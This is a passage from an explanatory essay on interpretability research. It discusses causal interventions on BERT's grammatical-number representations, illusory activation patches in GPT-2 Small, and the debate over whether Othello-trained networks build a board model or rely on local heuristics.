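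They measured both in BERT with sentences like *the boy with the keys ___ the door*, where the verb should be *locks*, not *lock*. They tried to change the grammatical number of the subject, *boy*, from singular to plural without affecting that of *keys*. They checked the result with separate probes, trained on different data from the probes that guided the intervention.

Suppose that after the intervention one of these probes gives a probability of 0.9 that the subject is plural. Completeness *C* is then 0.9. Suppose also that the probability that the other noun is plural drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Selectivity *S* is 1 minus the change divided by the largest possible change:

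*S* = 1 − 0.3/0.9 ≈ 0.67

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*), or about 0.77 here. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but still has low reliability.

The table shows three of the six methods they compared, with each method's best settings for the last layer.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
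| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

INLP is the removal method that Elazar and colleagues used. AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but moves activations to the opposite side of each probe's boundary instead of deleting the direction. No method worked well everywhere. The nonlinear methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to newer models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

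INLP's low completeness is another reason to doubt that BERT makes no use of phrase boundaries, but the score may exaggerate the problem. Nouns in English sentences are singular or plural, so the checking probe was never trained on activations without number. When number is removed, the probe should give singular and plural equal probabilities, but it may strongly favor one because the activations are so unlike its training data. Canby and colleagues think this probably explains the low score.

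Because the check itself uses probes, it also can't show what the network could still use.

BERT originally chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, but with most settings, AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time. In the last layer, however, the activations at the blank have to specify the word that BERT will produce. The subject and verb have the same number in a grammatical sentence, so the intervention may have changed the verb directly. Changing the subject's number in an earlier layer, at the word *boy*, would better test whether BERT uses the subject to choose the verb.

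### A patch that creates a new path

An intervention can also produce exactly the expected answer through a route that the network never normally takes. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that copies its input *x* to its output *y*:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), *y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first also holds the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

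Suppose that the input is 2, so *h* = (2, 0, 2), and an experimenter wants to patch in activity from a run with the input 5, where *h* = (5, 0, 5). Replacing the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. But the experimenter might instead patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally, *v* = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along a direction changes only the part of *h* that lies along it:

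- The difference between the two runs along *v* is (5 − 2)/√2 = 3/√2.
- Adding this much of *v* to the original activations gives (2 + 1.5, 0 + 1.5, 2) = (3.5, 1.5, 2).
- The output is 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5.

This looks just as successful as patching the third unit. The disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the dormant unit, which the network never uses on its own.

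The same thing can happen in a real language model. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to somebody, GPT-2 Small fills in *Mary* as the recipient. Makelov and colleagues searched one part of the eighth layer for a direction that would reverse this preference when they replaced the model's value along it with the value from a sentence with the names in the other order. They measured how much the preference for the correct name shrank, with 100% meaning no preference on average.

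| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The whole part | −8% |
| The direction they found in it | 46.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% |
| A direction in the layer's combined output | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected component | 127.5% |

Patching the whole part slightly strengthened the correct preference, but patching one direction inside it almost halved the preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the direction's component that can't influence the output was removed. The direction in the layer's combined output kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

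Researchers disagree about how misleading such patches are. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that the effects can still be meaningful. The small network gives this view some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that its division into disconnected, dormant and working units is artificial, because one can choose different axes for the same hidden layer and make the suspicious direction the working unit. They argue that this is much harder in a language model, where the new axes would have to mix activations from different components.

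It is also possible that this part of GPT-2 contains two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel each other out. Patching one of them would then expose a real signal. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their results suggest a similar direction exists in almost any such part that lies between two communicating components.

The size of a patch and the size of its effect don't settle whether the patch is misleading. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the trustworthy direction in GPT-2 also had a larger effect than patching everything at the same place, so a larger effect doesn't prove an illusion. A misleading patch need not be unusually large either, because it never changes the activations by more than the full difference between the two runs.

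### A board that the moves do not show

Even a perfect intervention on an internal structure shows only that the network uses it. Suppose a network reads *[dry fur] [rubs skin]*, including the brackets, and stores them. Moving a stored bracket might change how the network interprets the sentence. If it did, the network would be using phrases, but it would have copied them from the input rather than built them.

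The board game Othello makes copying much less likely. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and it is legal only if it flips at least one. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network trained on lists of moves without being given the rules or the board. The network learned to predict legal moves, with an accuracy above 99% according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025).

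The list of moves doesn't include which discs have flipped. In the usual starting position, for example, the disc on D4 is white. Black can begin by playing D3, which turns it black, and White can answer with C3, which turns it white again, but D4 appears in neither move. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that the moves and the rules together determine the board, and that whether a move is legal depends on discs across the whole board.

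Probes could recover the board position from the activations of a network that predicts moves in a game. When researchers edited the activations to represent a board with one square changed, the predicted moves changed to match. The network therefore uses something close to the information the probes recovered when it predicts moves. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar results for a network that learned chess.

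These edits don't directly test how the network arrived at the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a game in a way that makes the difference clear. A game has a starting board and two rules:

- An update rule takes a board and a move and gives the next board.
- A validation rule takes a board and gives the legal moves.

Editing a network's internal board and checking its next prediction tests whether the network does something like validation, but to build the board, the network needs something like the update rule.

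*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes work in which Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to identify which discs were flipping at each move. This is also some evidence of updating, since a network that updates a board, unlike one that only stores the result, would need this information. But a probe alone can't show that the network uses the flips to update anything.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that the researchers edited the board by changing activations at several layers. It describes the board as "synthesized gradually by multiple layers" while other parts of the network are already using it. Later layers could partly undo an edit by adding more information from the original moves. This fits the idea that the network builds the board step by step, but it makes it hard to separate the building from the use.

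### One model or many local rules

Researchers also dispute what kind of process produces the board. One view is summed up in the title of a post cited by *From States to Dynamics* (2026), *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. On this view, the network relies on many separate rules that each cover a small situation. One rule might turn D4 white if White has just played C3, D4 is black and E5 is white. The network could have hundreds of these rules without any general procedure for following a line across the board.

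Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence that the models learn the board layout. The similarity makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because different networks could also learn similar sets of local rules.

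The two views overlap, because a set of local rules that covered every case would compute the board correctly, and the network would still have built it. The views make different predictions where the rules have gaps. If two games reach the same board through different moves, and the same player moves next, a network with one complete board should predict the same legal moves for both. A network with incomplete local rules might be right after a common sequence of moves and wrong after an unusual one. If unusual games were rare, these errors would barely lower average accuracy.

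### What would count as building

To show that a network built a structure, researchers first need to show that the structure was less accessible to the same kind of probe in the input or an early layer than in a later one. In the network that adds 2, 3 and 4, a probe that reads one unit at a time finds the sum of the first two numbers in the hidden layer but not in the input. A linear probe can read the sum from either, because it can add the two inputs itself, so by that measure the network hasn't made the sum more accessible.

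Othello provides a better test, but only for the colours of the discs. The four central squares start with discs on them, and any other square is occupied if someone has played there, so a linear probe can read occupancy directly from the moves. After 20 moves, there are 24 discs and 40 empty squares. A probe that identified every occupied square but assigned colours at random would be right on about 40 + 12 = 52 of the 64 squares, or 81%. It could score higher, still without tracking any flips, by giving each disc the colour of the player who placed it. Researchers should therefore compare a probe on the activations with the same kind of probe on the list of moves, including who made each one.

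A structure may become more accessible in a later layer only because that layer receives information from another position where the structure was already explicit. Researchers therefore also need to find the components that compute the structure. Disabling those components should remove the structure from later layers while leaving the components' inputs intact, and restoring their output should bring the structure back.

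Wang and colleagues came close to this in the analysis of GPT-2 that Makelov and colleagues build on. Four attention heads, the components that move information between words, signal which of the two names in the sentence occurs twice and should therefore be avoided. Heads in later layers use this signal to select the other name. The direction with the 140.7% effect lies between these two groups of heads, so the analysis describes both what writes the signal and what reads it.

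A similar test for grammatical structure could use *the boy with the keys ___ the door*. Researchers would look for the heads that bring the number of *boy* to the blank and then disable them. A probe should still find the number at *boy* but no longer at the blank, and the model should start choosing verbs that agree with *keys*. The heads might only be selecting the first noun, so they would also need to be tested on sentences such as *after finding the keys, the boy ___ the door*. If the same heads still selected *boy*, a first-noun rule could not explain it, and a nearest-noun rule would have selected *keys* in the original sentence.
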